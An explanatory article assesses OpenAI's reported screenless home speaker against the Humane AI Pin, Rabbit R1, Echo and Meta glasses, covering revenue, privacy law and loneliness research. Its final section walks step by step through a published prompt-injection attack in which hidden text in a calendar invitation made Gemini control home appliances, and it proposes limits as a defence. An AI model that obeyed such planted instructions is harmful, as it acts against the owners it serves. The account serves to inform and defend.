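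Forlini and Herrera describe hardware as a way for OpenAI to lock in customers even when its models are no better than a rival's, and to stop competitors from cutting off access to its models. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told them that OpenAI is "being forced to build hardware" to gain more control over the user experience. He said OpenAI's biggest challenge is making something people will buy.

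ChatGPT could gradually lose users to the phone's own assistant, which can start with a press of the side button and act inside other apps. Many people will use whatever is easiest. Apple and Google are unlikely to ban ChatGPT, because a ban would anger customers and invite antitrust complaints. Apple has also long taken up to 30 percent of subscriptions bought inside iPhone apps. For ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, that is up to $72 per subscriber in the first year.

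This is the best argument for OpenAI hardware, but again the speaker would solve only part of the problem, because its owner would still carry a phone and use ChatGPT on it. OpenAI would need a successful phone of its own to solve all of it, which may be why reports of one keep appearing.

Altman and Ive give a different explanation. They started with the idea of a purpose-built computer for every ChatGPT subscriber, according to Quartz. PYMNTS's *Ive and Altman Put Two-Year Timeline on OpenAI's First Device* reports that Altman has since said the device should take fewer steps to use. Both explanations can be true, since a company that controls the hardware can also remove steps that Apple's software requires.

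### The share sale

OpenAI is preparing to go public and is aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, Claims Journal reported. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The target valuation is 28 times that revenue, so investors would have to expect a lot of growth. A new line of products designed by Ive would help OpenAI argue that it can grow that much, even before it sold any of them.

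But the share sale can't be the original reason for the device, because Altman and Ive began working together in 2023. The sale is more likely to affect when OpenAI shows the product and how ambitiously the company describes it.

### What would ten million speakers bring in?

Selling ten million units at the reported price of about $300 would bring in about $3 billion before costs. Ten million units would be a lot for a first product. Qualcomm's chief executive told Axios in January 2026 that the whole industry was shipping about 10 million AI glasses a year.

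At the November pace, $3 billion is 6 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, and customers would pay it only once. Ads would bring in the same amount every year if the Cyber Monday pace held, and OpenAI wouldn't have to manufacture anything or handle returns. That ad revenue would be only $2.50 a year for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September.

Subscriptions are worth far more per person. In May 2025 about 4 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users paid, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's bold vision for ChatGPT seems poised for a familiar business model*. If the same share of today's users paid $20 a month, OpenAI would collect about $11.5 billion a year. The estimate is rough because the share may have changed and individual plans range from $8 to $200 a month. If another 1 percent of users subscribed to Plus, that would add $2.9 billion a year, nearly as much as selling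 ten million speakers once.

Suppose the device "matters" if it adds $5 billion a year, a tenth of current revenue. The table shows what that would take.

| Source of revenue | Amount | How often | Share of $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million devices at $300 | $3 billion | Once | 6% |
| 17 million devices at $300 | $5 billion | Once | 10% |
| 100 million devices at $300 | $30 billion | Once | 60% |
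| 2.5 million added Plus subscribers | $0.6 billion | Every year | 1% |
| 10 million added Plus subscribers | $2.4 billion | Every year | 5% |
| 21 million added Plus subscribers | $5 billion | Every year | 10% |
| Ads at the Cyber Monday pace | $3 billion | Every year | 6% |

OpenAI would have to sell 17 million devices every year if it relied on hardware alone. Apple sold only about 6 million first-generation iPhones. Reaching Altman's reported goal of 100 million units would transform OpenAI's finances, but nothing reported about the speaker suggests sales on that scale.

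Added subscriptions are a harder route than they seem, because the first customers for a $300 ChatGPT speaker will mostly be people who already like ChatGPT, and many will already have Plus. If a quarter of ten million buyers were new subscribers, they would add $600 million a year in revenue.

Keeping existing subscribers could be worth more. If ten million people kept Plus for a year longer because they owned the speaker, OpenAI would take in an extra $2.4 billion. This lock-in is probably the device's most realistic contribution. The speaker would do little for OpenAI's business customers, who provide more than half of revenue according to Sacra, an investor-research site.

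### The case against

OpenAI's device has to be useful in ways that neither a phone nor a cheap smart speaker is. A phone already has a camera and microphones, and people take it everywhere and know how to use it. OpenAI's supporters can point out that a phone's camera is blocked when it's in a pocket, and that someone with wet hands would rather speak to a device on the counter than unlock a screen. Both points are true, but ordinary smart speakers already cover many of those moments.

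Hardware also earns thin margins. Bonifacic (2026) argues in *Smart speakers could help OpenAI lose even more money* that a smart speaker "won't save OpenAI". Amazon's losses on Alexa are a discouraging precedent. If OpenAI kept 20 percent of a $300 price after manufacturing and shipping, it would make $60 per device, or $600 million on ten million devices. A metal case and a motor make even that margin hard to reach. The usual reply is that OpenAI can sell the hardware at cost and profit from subscriptions.

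Computing costs make the subscription close to essential. Suppose GPT-Live costs OpenAI 1 cent a minute to run, a fifth of what developers pay, and an owner talks to the speaker for 20 minutes a day. Those conversations would cost OpenAI $73 a year and use up the $60 profit in about ten months. A Plus subscription would cover that cost more than three times over.

The best reply to this objection is that costs are falling. In July OpenAI reported that it had cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent, and some conversations with the speaker would replace ones that people now have on their phones. But a device that watches a room and offers advice would need more computing than one that only answers questions. Friar has also said that OpenAI would have grown faster with more computing power, and OpenAI can't sell businesses the capacity it uses for speaker owners who don't subscribe.

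### Would the device carry ads?

OpenAI has apparently not said whether the device will carry ads. Its January and August advertising announcements cover ChatGPT but not hardware. In January, the company promised always to offer a way to avoid ads in ChatGPT, including an ad-free paid plan. If that promise extends to the speaker, subscribers could avoid ads there too, but owners using the free version might hear them.

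Matt Garbutt of the marketing company Brave Bison told Digiday in 2025 that subscriptions alone surely couldn't fund millions of AI companions, and that ads would probably follow once the hardware sold in large numbers. OpenAI has little reason to hurry at present. At $2.50 per user, ads on ten million devices would earn $25 million a year. Speaker owners are probably worth several times the worldwide average to advertisers, but even $250 million would be little reward for annoying people who had just paid $300. If OpenAI met its 2030 forecast with today's number of users, ads would bring in about $83 per person, and the company would be much more tempted to put them on the device.

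The current ad format, a labeled box below the answer that readers can ignore, would also not work without a screen. Listeners would have to wait for a spoken ad to finish, and after a question about the weather, the ad might last longer than the answer. Product suggestions would be less intrusive. If someone asks the speaker to order coconut milk, it has to choose a brand, and a company might pay to be chosen. OpenAI would then find it hard to keep ads separate from answers, as it has promised.

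Contextual data would make such ads more valuable. ChatGPT's ad system already uses the current conversation and, depending on the user's country and settings, their other ChatGPT activity. OpenAI has not said whether the system would also use images and sound a device captures at home.

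## Why did the Humane AI Pin and Rabbit R1 fail, and does the comparison hold?

The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1 failed because they were slow and unreliable, and because their buyers already owned phones that did the same jobs better. AI models have improved enough since 2024 to fix much of the slowness and many of the errors, so OpenAI's speaker would probably work far better than either gadget. But it would still compete with phones, which have access to the same models, so the comparison holds only partly. Amazon's Echo is a closer match. It sold very well, but Amazon's devices business lost billions.

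### The Humane AI Pin

Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, two former Apple employees, founded Humane in 2018. They unveiled the AI Pin in November 2023 and began shipping it in April 2024. The pin was a small aluminum computer that attached to clothes with a magnet. It had a camera, microphone and speaker, and it could project green text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699, plus $24 a month for a phone number, mobile data and AI models. Humane promised that owners could spend less time on their phones and be more present, which is close to what Altman and Ive promise now.

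Reviewers liked the pin's build but little else. Wong reported in *Humane’s Ai Pin Isn't Ready to Replace Your Phone* that the pin could take six seconds to answer a question about the weather, while Siri and Alexa answered almost immediately. Pierce estimated in *Humane AI Pin review* that three or four requests failed for every one that worked. About half of his calls did not go through, and the pin could not set a timer. TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup* highlighted a case in which the pin misidentified the Brooklyn Bridge after 13 seconds.

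The pin also overheated. Pierce could feel the warmth after a few minutes of use, and he often got a warning that the pin needed to cool down. Battery life varied a lot. His pin, fully charged and with a spare battery attached, once died in five hours while sitting untouched in his backpack. A reviewer quoted by ZDNET got most of a day by swapping batteries.

Humane hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year. By the summer of 2024 it had sold about 10,000 and taken back 3,000, according to internal documents obtained by The Verge and summarized in Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins*. Humane said the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not name them. The company could not resell the returned pins, reportedly because its carrier, T-Mobile, had no way to assign a pin to a second owner.

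The 7,000 pins in customers' hands would have earned Humane about $5 million from hardware and $2 million a year from subscriptions. *The downfall of AI startup Humane* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that the company's investors, including Altman, had put in more than $240 million. In October 2024, Humane cut the pin's price to $499 for a version with fewer accessories.

In February 2025 HP agreed to buy parts of Humane for $116 million (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). Lazzaro's figure of $166 million is probably a typo. Humane was once worth $850 million on paper, according to Gizmodo's *Humane Bricks Its AI Pin as It Gets Acquired by HP*. HP took the operating system, some staff, and more than 300 patents and patent applications, but not the pin business.

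Humane gave owners ten days' notice before disconnecting the pins from its servers on February 28, 2025. After that, the pins could only display their battery level, according to The Decoder's *Humane ends its AI pin in ten days* (2025). Owners had to download their photos and notes before Humane deleted them. Some could claim a refund until February 27, but TechSpot reported that many would get nothing. Someone who bought a pin in April 2024 could have spent about $940 on a device that worked for less than 11 months.

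Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* argued that HP should pay refunds anyway, and that companies shouldn't be able to avoid such obligations by buying only the software and patents. OpenAI is much richer than Humane was and much less likely to disappear. But if its speaker depends on servers as heavily as the reports suggest, OpenAI could also end the product by switching them off.

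### The Rabbit R1

Rabbit, a startup led by Jesse Lyu, introduced the R1 at the CES trade show in January 2024 and began shipping it that April. The R1 was a bright orange handheld device with a camera, a button for talking and a 2.88-inch touchscreen. It cost $199 and had no subscription, although owners had to pay for mobile data to use it away from Wi-Fi. Lyu called it "the simplest computer", according to Dezeen's *Rabbit reimagines the digital experience with AI-powered R1 device*.

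Rabbit said its "large action model" would operate apps for the user. The user would ask for a taxi or groceries, and software on Rabbit's servers would go through the steps on the relevant website. Rabbit had said internally that it would be happy to sell 500 devices on the first day, and it sold 10,000, according to TweakTown's *Rabbit sells more than 10,000 units*.

The R1 did not live up to this. The Verge called it "unfinished" because it couldn't do promised tasks such as creating spreadsheets and sending emails, GZERO Media reported, and Ars Technica found it "completely non-viable". City AM's *Rabbit R1 founder defends ‘unfinished’ AI gadget* reported that owners complained about its speed and functions, and that some called it a scam. Lyu replied that the first iPhone had no app store either. That is true, but the first iPhone could make calls, play music and browse the web at launch.

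Rabbit still sold more than 100,000 R1s, ten times Humane's total at less than a third of the price. Few buyers seem to have kept using them. Five months after the launch, Lyu told Fast Company that the R1 had about 5,000 users, which 9to5Google took to mean daily users. Davis, in *Only 5,000 people are using the Rabbit R1 at any given time*, took it to mean people using an R1 at any one moment. On Davis's reading, the average R1 would have been in use for 72 minutes a day, which is hard to believe given the reviews. The daily reading is more plausible, unless Rabbit was counting every R1 that was switched on.

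Unlike Humane, Rabbit kept going. Fortune (2024) reported that Rabbit had released more than 20 updates by November 2024, when it added a mode for teaching the R1 new tasks. The company released a redesigned operating system in September 2025, and in January 2026 it said it was working on a second gadget, for AI-assisted programming. It is unclear how many people still use an R1.

### What better models can fix, and what they can't

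The models were a large part of the problem in 2024. When Wong pointed the pin at his living room, it correctly described his cat and computer but also mentioned trees outside the window, although it was 1:29 a.m. and the blinds were down. When he asked how it knew, it added a white house and thin clouds. It eventually answered that the description was based on a "simulated scene analysis".

Models make such mistakes much less often now, but a household gadget has to be very reliable. If its owner makes 20 requests a day, a 95 percent success rate means about one failure a day. At 99 percent, it would fail about once every five days. By Pierce's estimate, his pin would have failed on at least 15 of those 20 requests.

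Better models and engineering have also shortened the wait. A round trip to a server over the mobile network usually takes around a tenth of a second, so the network alone can't explain a 10-second wait unless the signal is very poor. Most of the pin's delay probably came from Humane's servers. To review a restaurant, for example, the pin had to take a photo, identify the place, search the web and compose an answer, one step after another. GPT-Live typically starts replying in about a second, though an answer that needs a web search can still take much longer.

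Better AI models don't reduce heat or extend battery life, and running a more demanding one on the device would make both problems worse. OpenAI's choice of a speaker helps with both. A speaker the size of a hockey puck has roughly three times the pin's exposed surface, so the same power would warm it about a third as much. Nobody has to wear it, and it can sit on a charger overnight.

Access to other companies' services has improved, but only partly because of the models. The pin could play music only from Tidal, could not read its owner's calendar and came with a new phone number. Today's models are much better at operating websites, which is what Rabbit was trying to do. But they still need permission to use some services. For example, a model can't send a text through Apple's iMessage unless Apple allows it. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that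 the speaker will respond to messages, control appliances, play media and draw on its owner's emails. OpenAI will need other companies to cooperate on most of these.

Competing with the phone is the hardest problem, because every improvement in AI models also improves the phone. In 2024 the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee found that a modern smartphone did everything Humane's pin did "better and faster".

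Pierce did find an unexpected use for the pin. He realized how often his hands were full of groceries, leashes or children, and how often he picked up his phone to send one text and ended up on TikTok. He wanted what Humane was selling, but the pin didn't work. That need gives OpenAI an opening, although ordinary smart speakers already meet much of it inside the home.

Both startups also launched too early. Lyu told Lazzaro that Rabbit lacked a big company's money and had to move fast to stay competitive. OpenAI can wait longer, and it has already thrown out at least one prototype, so a 2027 sale date is, if anything, a mildly good sign for the speaker.

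### The three products compared

The details about OpenAI's speaker in this table come from press reports, mostly Bloomberg's, as relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez and by TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of the speaker.

| | Humane AI Pin | Rabbit R1 | OpenAI's speaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $699, later $499 | $199 | $300 to $400 |
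| Subscription | $24 a month, required | None | Unknown |
| Display | Projector | 2.88-inch touchscreen | None |
| Where people use it | On their clothes | In the hand | Around the home |
| Delay | 6 to 13 seconds in bad cases | Slow, according to owners | About 1 second for GPT-Live in ChatGPT |
| Errors | Three or four failures per success | Could not do some promised tasks | Untested |
| Heat and battery | Overheated; sometimes lasted only hours | Battery about a quarter the size of a phone's | Untested, but larger and not worn |
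| Access to services | Tidal for music; no calendar | A few, through Rabbit's servers | Reportedly messages, email, media and appliances |
| Could a phone do the job better? | Almost always | Almost always | Often, unless the owner's hands are busy |
| Units sold | About 10,000 by summer 2024 | More than 100,000 | None yet |

The pin and the R1 were only partly screenless, although people often describe them and OpenAI's device that way. The R1 had a real screen and failed anyway, so the lack of a screen can't be the whole explanation. The pin's projector was a poor substitute for a screen. Its display was almost invisible in bright light, and to enter a passcode the wearer had to move a hand back and forth through the numbers. Pierce thought a small touchscreen would have done all of this better.

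OpenAI's speaker has no display or awkward substitute for one. Its lights and moving parts can show that it is listening or responding, but they can't show a list of six restaurants. The speaker will have to read the list aloud, shorten it or send it to a phone.

### What Ive and Altman have said

Ive told Bloomberg in May 2025, when OpenAI announced the io purchase, that the Humane AI Pin and Rabbit R1 were "very poor products". He also complained of "an absence of new ways of thinking expressed in products", as Lawler reported.

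Ive was right about the quality, but his diagnosis doesn't fit the pin very well. Projecting a computer's menus onto a person's hand was a new way of thinking. The pin failed because its new ideas worked badly and even familiar features, such as phone calls, were unreliable. Ive was also announcing a competing product at the time.

The pin is also an uncomfortable precedent for him because of who made it. Chaudhri had spent over 20 years at Apple, and Humane also hired Ken Kocienda, who invented the iPhone's autocorrect. Wong compared the pin's craftsmanship to the iPhone's and admired even the hinge on its charging case. Former Apple designers working on a calmer alternative to the phone had already produced a beautiful object that very few people wanted. Ive's involvement makes it likely that OpenAI's speaker will look and feel good, but it is much weaker evidence that people will use it.

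Altman invested in Humane, whose pin used OpenAI's models along with others. In the spring of 2024, GZERO Media reported that he had recently said people probably don't need a standalone device for AI, although he had reportedly already discussed building hardware with Ive. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant that AI didn't need a device to succeed, which is still true of ChatGPT.

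### The Echo is the closer comparison

Amazon introduced the Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa, in 2014. Like OpenAI's speaker, it sits in the home, and people talk to it from across the room, often while doing something else. By early 2025 Amazon counted more than 600 million Alexa devices, including some from other manufacturers, so people will buy a talking speaker, at least a cheap one.

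Smart speaker owners don't ask their speakers for much. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing internal Amazon documents, that most people used Alexa to play music, set timers and turn on lights. One reason is that a speaker can't show its owner what else it can do. A phone displays its apps every time someone unlocks it, while the owner of an Echo has to remember a feature or guess that it exists. Pierce had the same trouble with the pin. Mark Gurman, who later broke much of the news about OpenAI's speaker, argued in his review of the pin that voice was not a practical interface and that this was why interest in smart speakers had faded.

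Amazon sold many Echos cheaply and hoped to earn the money back later, partly through shopping, but timers and weather reports bring in no revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, though that figure also covers Kindles and Fire TV products. OpenAI reportedly plans to let people buy things by showing their faces to the speaker. This would make voice shopping more convenient, but there is little evidence that inconvenience stopped Echo owners from shopping.

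OpenAI's supporters can argue that the old Alexa wasn't clever enough to be worth talking to. Amazon has been testing this since 2025 with Alexa+, which uses large language models and costs $20 a month or is free with Amazon Prime. Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. It converses much better than the old Alexa but has been less dependable at some simple tasks. In late 2025 Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, complained that Alexa+ kept failing to run her coffee machine and gave a different explanation almost every time.

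The reason is technical. The old Alexa matched each request to one of a fixed set of commands, so a phrase that worked once would work again. A language model writes a new command each time, so it can understand unusual wording but may also get a familiar request wrong.

Google has had similar results. In June 2026 it released a speaker designed for its Gemini models, with an announced price of $100. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, reviewers praised the natural conversation, especially a live chat feature that costs extra, but found that the speaker ignored some questions and got confused. OpenAI may do better, since it designed GPT-Live for this kind of conversation. But Amazon and Google have strong models and years of experience with household speakers, and neither has yet made one that is both conversational and dependable.

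The reported personality of OpenAI's speaker also has a precedent in ElliQ, a companion for older adults that Intuition Robotics released in 2022. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as resembling a desk lamp with moving parts and says it starts conversations several times a day with jokes or questions. It also tracks appointments and health readings such as blood pressure. ElliQ is aimed at people who may welcome the company, but a busy household might not want a speaker that tells jokes.

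The Echo's history therefore suggests that OpenAI's speaker could work and sell well, but people could still use it mostly for music and timers, which is a different risk from the one that ended the pin. At $300 to $400, it would cost three or four times as much as Google's, and OpenAI would be paying for a much more expensive model than those tasks require.

### Why Meta's glasses sold

One AI gadget, the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, has clearly succeeded. Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica released them in October 2023 for $299. They have a camera, microphones and small speakers in an ordinary-looking frame. EssilorLuxottica said in February 2026 that it had sold more than 7 million pairs of its smart glasses with Meta in 2025, compared with about 2 million in the previous two years combined. The 2025 sales average about 19,000 pairs a day, roughly twice the number of pins Humane sold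 in several months.

Meta's glasses had no advantage in battery life. The reviewer who got most of a day from the pin said the glasses lasted only a few hours. The glasses also didn't start with better AI, since Meta's assistant gained the ability to answer questions about what the camera sees only after they were on sale.

The Ray-Ban smart glasses succeeded mostly because they are useful even when their AI fails, whereas the Humane pin had very little use without its AI. They work as ordinary sunglasses and also take photos, play music and handle calls. They connect to the owner's phone, so they don't need a second phone number and can leave much of the computing to it. People can try them on in shops that already sell glasses, and many customers need a pair anyway.

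The glasses can also take a picture of what the wearer is looking at while both hands are free, which is harder with a phone. Humane tried this too, but Wong found that the pin's photos were often tilted or aimed too low because the camera sat on his chest.

OpenAI's speaker would do moderately well by this standard. It could presumably play music even if its owner never had a conversation with ChatGPT. But a loudspeaker that shares a case the size of a hockey puck with a battery, a camera and a motor is unlikely to sound as good as a larger one at the same price. Most buyers would be paying for the assistant, so it would have to be good from the first day.

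## What risks does a listening, watching companion bring into a home?

Privacy is the best-documented risk. Earlier smart speakers recorded people by accident, and Amazon kept children's recordings it should have deleted. The evidence that talking to an AI makes people lonelier or dependent is weaker, and the effects measured so far are mostly small. A hijacking is less likely but could do a lot of damage at once, since OpenAI's device will reportedly read its owner's emails and control appliances. If the device also acts without being asked, it will make mistakes, and the owner's ability to undo them will matter most.

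### What the team had not settled

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported unsolved problems with the device, including the assistant's personality and privacy. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI's always-on AI device is plagued by various issues* (2025), sources told the newspaper that the device would be always on, with no wake word, and that its sensors would collect information all day to build the assistant's "memory". The team was trying to stop the assistant from talking too much or dragging out conversations. One source called these problems a normal part of developing a product.

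OpenAI had to give the assistant a personality that was neither too flattering nor too blunt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new AI device reportedly faces technical hurdles* quotes one source as saying the aim was a computer that acts as a friend but "isn't your weird AI girlfriend". Personality also affects privacy, because people tell a likable assistant more, which gives OpenAI more to protect.

OpenAI had apparently published no privacy rules for the device by early December 2026. Altman's closest statement on the subject is a podcast remark that he finds it "very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera and a light", meaning smart glasses. A TechRadar opinion piece from September 2026, *Sam Altman says camera-equipped smart glasses make him ‘very uncomfortable’*, took this as a clue that OpenAI would avoid pointing cameras at everyone. But the speaker reportedly has a camera and lights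 too. It would be less obtrusive than glasses, though a dinner guest would still have to wonder what it was recording.

Tony Fadell claims that OpenAI wants its own hardware to get contextual data that Apple withholds. Asked about this, OpenAI responded with a video in which Altman says AI needs a new kind of product, according to 凤凰网's *iPod之父”：OpenAI曾邀乔纳森·艾维打造实体AI设备，因为苹果永远不会提供数据* (2026). In that response, OpenAI disputes the motive but doesn't explain what it would do with the data.

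### Recording people who never agreed

When an ordinary smart speaker mistakes other speech for its wake word, it sends a piece of private conversation to a server. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television shows to popular speakers, twice, and counted activations when nobody had said the wake word. They saw rates as high as 0.95 an hour. On some speakers, a tenth of these activations lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to catch a sentence or two. At the highest rate, a home with the television on for four hours a day would get nearly 1,400 false activations a year, though newer speakers may do better.

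Without a wake word, the device has to analyze all the speech it hears to work out whether someone is talking to it. If a small model on the device does this and discards the sound, little data leaves the house, but if OpenAI's servers do it, they receive everything said in the room.

The speaker is also meant to be moved around the home. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* that its owner could carry it from the laundry room to the kitchen and later leave it in a bedroom to play music. A camera can do much more harm beside a bed than on a kitchen counter.

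How long OpenAI keeps a household's records depends almost entirely on policy and law, because storage costs are too low to force it to delete much. If a family speaks 30,000 words a day at home, a year of transcripts takes up about 66 megabytes, the size of a few dozen phone photos.

Amazon's record shows why a policy alone is not very reassuring. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accused the company of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon disputed the claims but agreed to pay a $25 million penalty, equal to about 23 minutes of its sales that year.

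### What the law requires

American law on recording is a patchwork, and legislators wrote most of it before household devices could hold a conversation.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Someone intentionally intercepts a private conversation | Consent from at least one person in the conversation |
| California's eavesdropping law, with similar laws in about a dozen states | Someone records a confidential conversation | Consent from everyone in it |
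| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | A service is aimed at children under 13, or its operator knows it is collecting a child's data | Notice to parents and their verifiable consent; deletion when the data is no longer needed |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | A company collects face scans or voiceprints | Written notice and a signed release first |

Suppose the owner is upstairs while her babysitter talks to a friend in the kitchen. If the device sends their conversation to a server, it could violate even the federal rule, because neither of them has agreed. If the recording was accidental, OpenAI could argue that it lacked intent, but Apple faced similar claims over Siri and agreed in 2025 to pay $95 million to settle them. Deleting the audio afterwards may not solve the problem either, since the federal law covers acquiring the contents of a conversation, whether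 or not anyone keeps a copy.

Children pose an even harder problem. OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 from ChatGPT, but nothing stops a six-year-old from talking to a speaker in the living room. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it sells a general product and doesn't know who is speaking, because the device is designed to remember the family. The FTC's updated COPPA rule, which companies had to follow from April 2026, counts voiceprints and face templates as personal information and forbids keeping children's data indefinitely. It also requires separate consent before a company gives a child's data to others for advertising or for training AI.

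A device that recognizes its owner by face also has to examine guests' faces to determine that they are not the owner. The Ninth Circuit held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover non-users' face data if it could not identify them. OpenAI could probably rely on this ruling if the device discarded guests' face data at once, but not if it stored the data to greet them on their next visit.

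### Who else could get the records

Courts can demand whatever a company keeps. In an Arkansas murder case, police sought recordings from a suspect's Echo, and Amazon resisted until he agreed to release them in 2017. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, and the order lasted until September. Altman acknowledged that summer that a court could make OpenAI hand over a user's most sensitive conversations. He argued that they deserve protection like that for talks with a doctor or lawyer, which they currently lack.

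OpenAI trains models on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. In 2025 it asked for separate permission before training on voice recordings, which would be a reasonable minimum for the smart speaker. But an owner can only agree for herself. If she opts in, her guests' voices could end up in the training data or in any profile OpenAI uses to choose ads.

Processing sound on the device, deleting it quickly and offering a guest mode would address much of the risk. But protections that depend on software can change later. In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting that had let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings off its servers, because its new AI features needed cloud processing.

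### Does talking to an AI make people dependent on it?

A humanlike voice could lead people to treat a machine as a friend, rely on it for comfort and see less of other people. The best experiment on this comes from researchers at MIT and OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), they asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about whatever they liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

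The table gives the regression coefficients. The voice columns compare people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, and a minus sign means a lower score.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | More daily use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Time with other people (0 to 5) | No clear difference | +0.03, not significant | −0.05 |
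| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Voice therefore looked slightly better than text, but the differences are tiny. A drop of 0.04 in average loneliness is equivalent to one person in 25 scoring one point lower.

Comparing voice with text at equal usage time may also make voice look better than it is, because voice led people to talk for longer. They spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. If longer use does any harm, the comparison leaves out that part of voice's effect.

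The last column is the worrying one, but its results are correlational. Fang and colleagues assigned participants to voice or text but let them choose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The advantage of voice also faded among heavy users. With the neutral voice, heavy users socialized less and had more problematic use than comparable text users. That is odd if a warm manner is what makes people dependent, and it suggests that making the speaker sound flatter would not protect users much.

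The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but holidays or the season could explain both changes. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The trial didn't test anything close to a companion that sits in the house all day and starts conversations itself.

### Newer studies, and young people

A study in Psychological Science followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) concluded from it that chatbots make people lonelier. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, is more careful, reporting that heavier use predicted more loneliness later and that lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. Moen's company makes an app, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. He also notes that in short experiments, a session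 with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. These findings are compatible because a chat can cheer someone up that evening and still leave them lonelier months later if it replaces calls to friends.

Most chatbot users say the technology hasn't changed how lonely they feel. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 45 percent reported no change, 10 percent felt less lonely and 5 percent felt lonelier. The other 40 percent had never used a chatbot. People are not very good at judging what caused a change in their own mood, so this is weak evidence either way.

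The largest recent survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, questioned 15,925 people (Век, *Исследование*, 2026) aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those with an AI companion also had human friends. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

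Young people who used AI as a friend were also lonelier. Gallup's researchers warned that they couldn't tell which caused which, or whether something else caused both. Three boys could give Gallup the same answers for different reasons. One changes schools, becomes lonely and then starts talking to ChatGPT. Another talks to ChatGPT every evening and stops calling his friends. The third has parents who work nights, which leaves him both lonely and free to chat.

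The correlation between companion use and loneliness could appear even if AI companions helped. If a companion lowered lonely teenagers' loneliness scores from 7 out of 10 to 6, they would still be lonelier than everyone else if the others averaged 4. Other parts of a young person's life probably matter more. The study tied wellbeing more closely to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026).

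A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1.8 million people. OpenAI has added break reminders and parental controls to ChatGPT, and the speaker could have both. It could also speak only when spoken to if a child is in the room. A trial before launch would be more useful. It would give some households the full companion and others a version that only answers questions, then follow both groups for six months. OpenAI has already helped run an experiment of this kind.

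### Commands from someone else

A smart speaker picks up every voice in the room, including those on television. In April 2017 Burger King ran an advertisement in which an actor asked Google's speaker about the Whopper, to make viewers' speakers read out a description of the burger. Within hours, Google stopped the ad from triggering them. Two years later, *Light Commands*, by Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, showed that a flickering laser aimed at the microphone could send silent commands to a voice assistant from as far as 110 meters away.

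Few burglars will bother with a laser. Text is the more realistic way in, because a language model can mistake instructions in the material it reads for instructions from its owner. Engineers call this prompt injection. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated it against Google's Gemini assistant in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025):

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its text.
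2. The victim asks Gemini what is on the calendar, and Gemini reads the invitation.
3. The victim later says something harmless, such as "thanks".
4. Gemini follows the hidden instructions and opens the window shutters or turns on the boiler.

Google added defenses before the researchers published. OpenAI's speaker would reportedly also have access to messages and control of appliances. Its camera would add another route for attacks, since a model that can read a food label can also read instructions printed on a parcel.

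Voice or face recognition would stop some visitors from giving commands, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the owner is the one asking the question. Limiting what the assistant can do after it reads a stranger's message is more effective. For example, it could be allowed to summarize an email but not to unlock a door in the same step.

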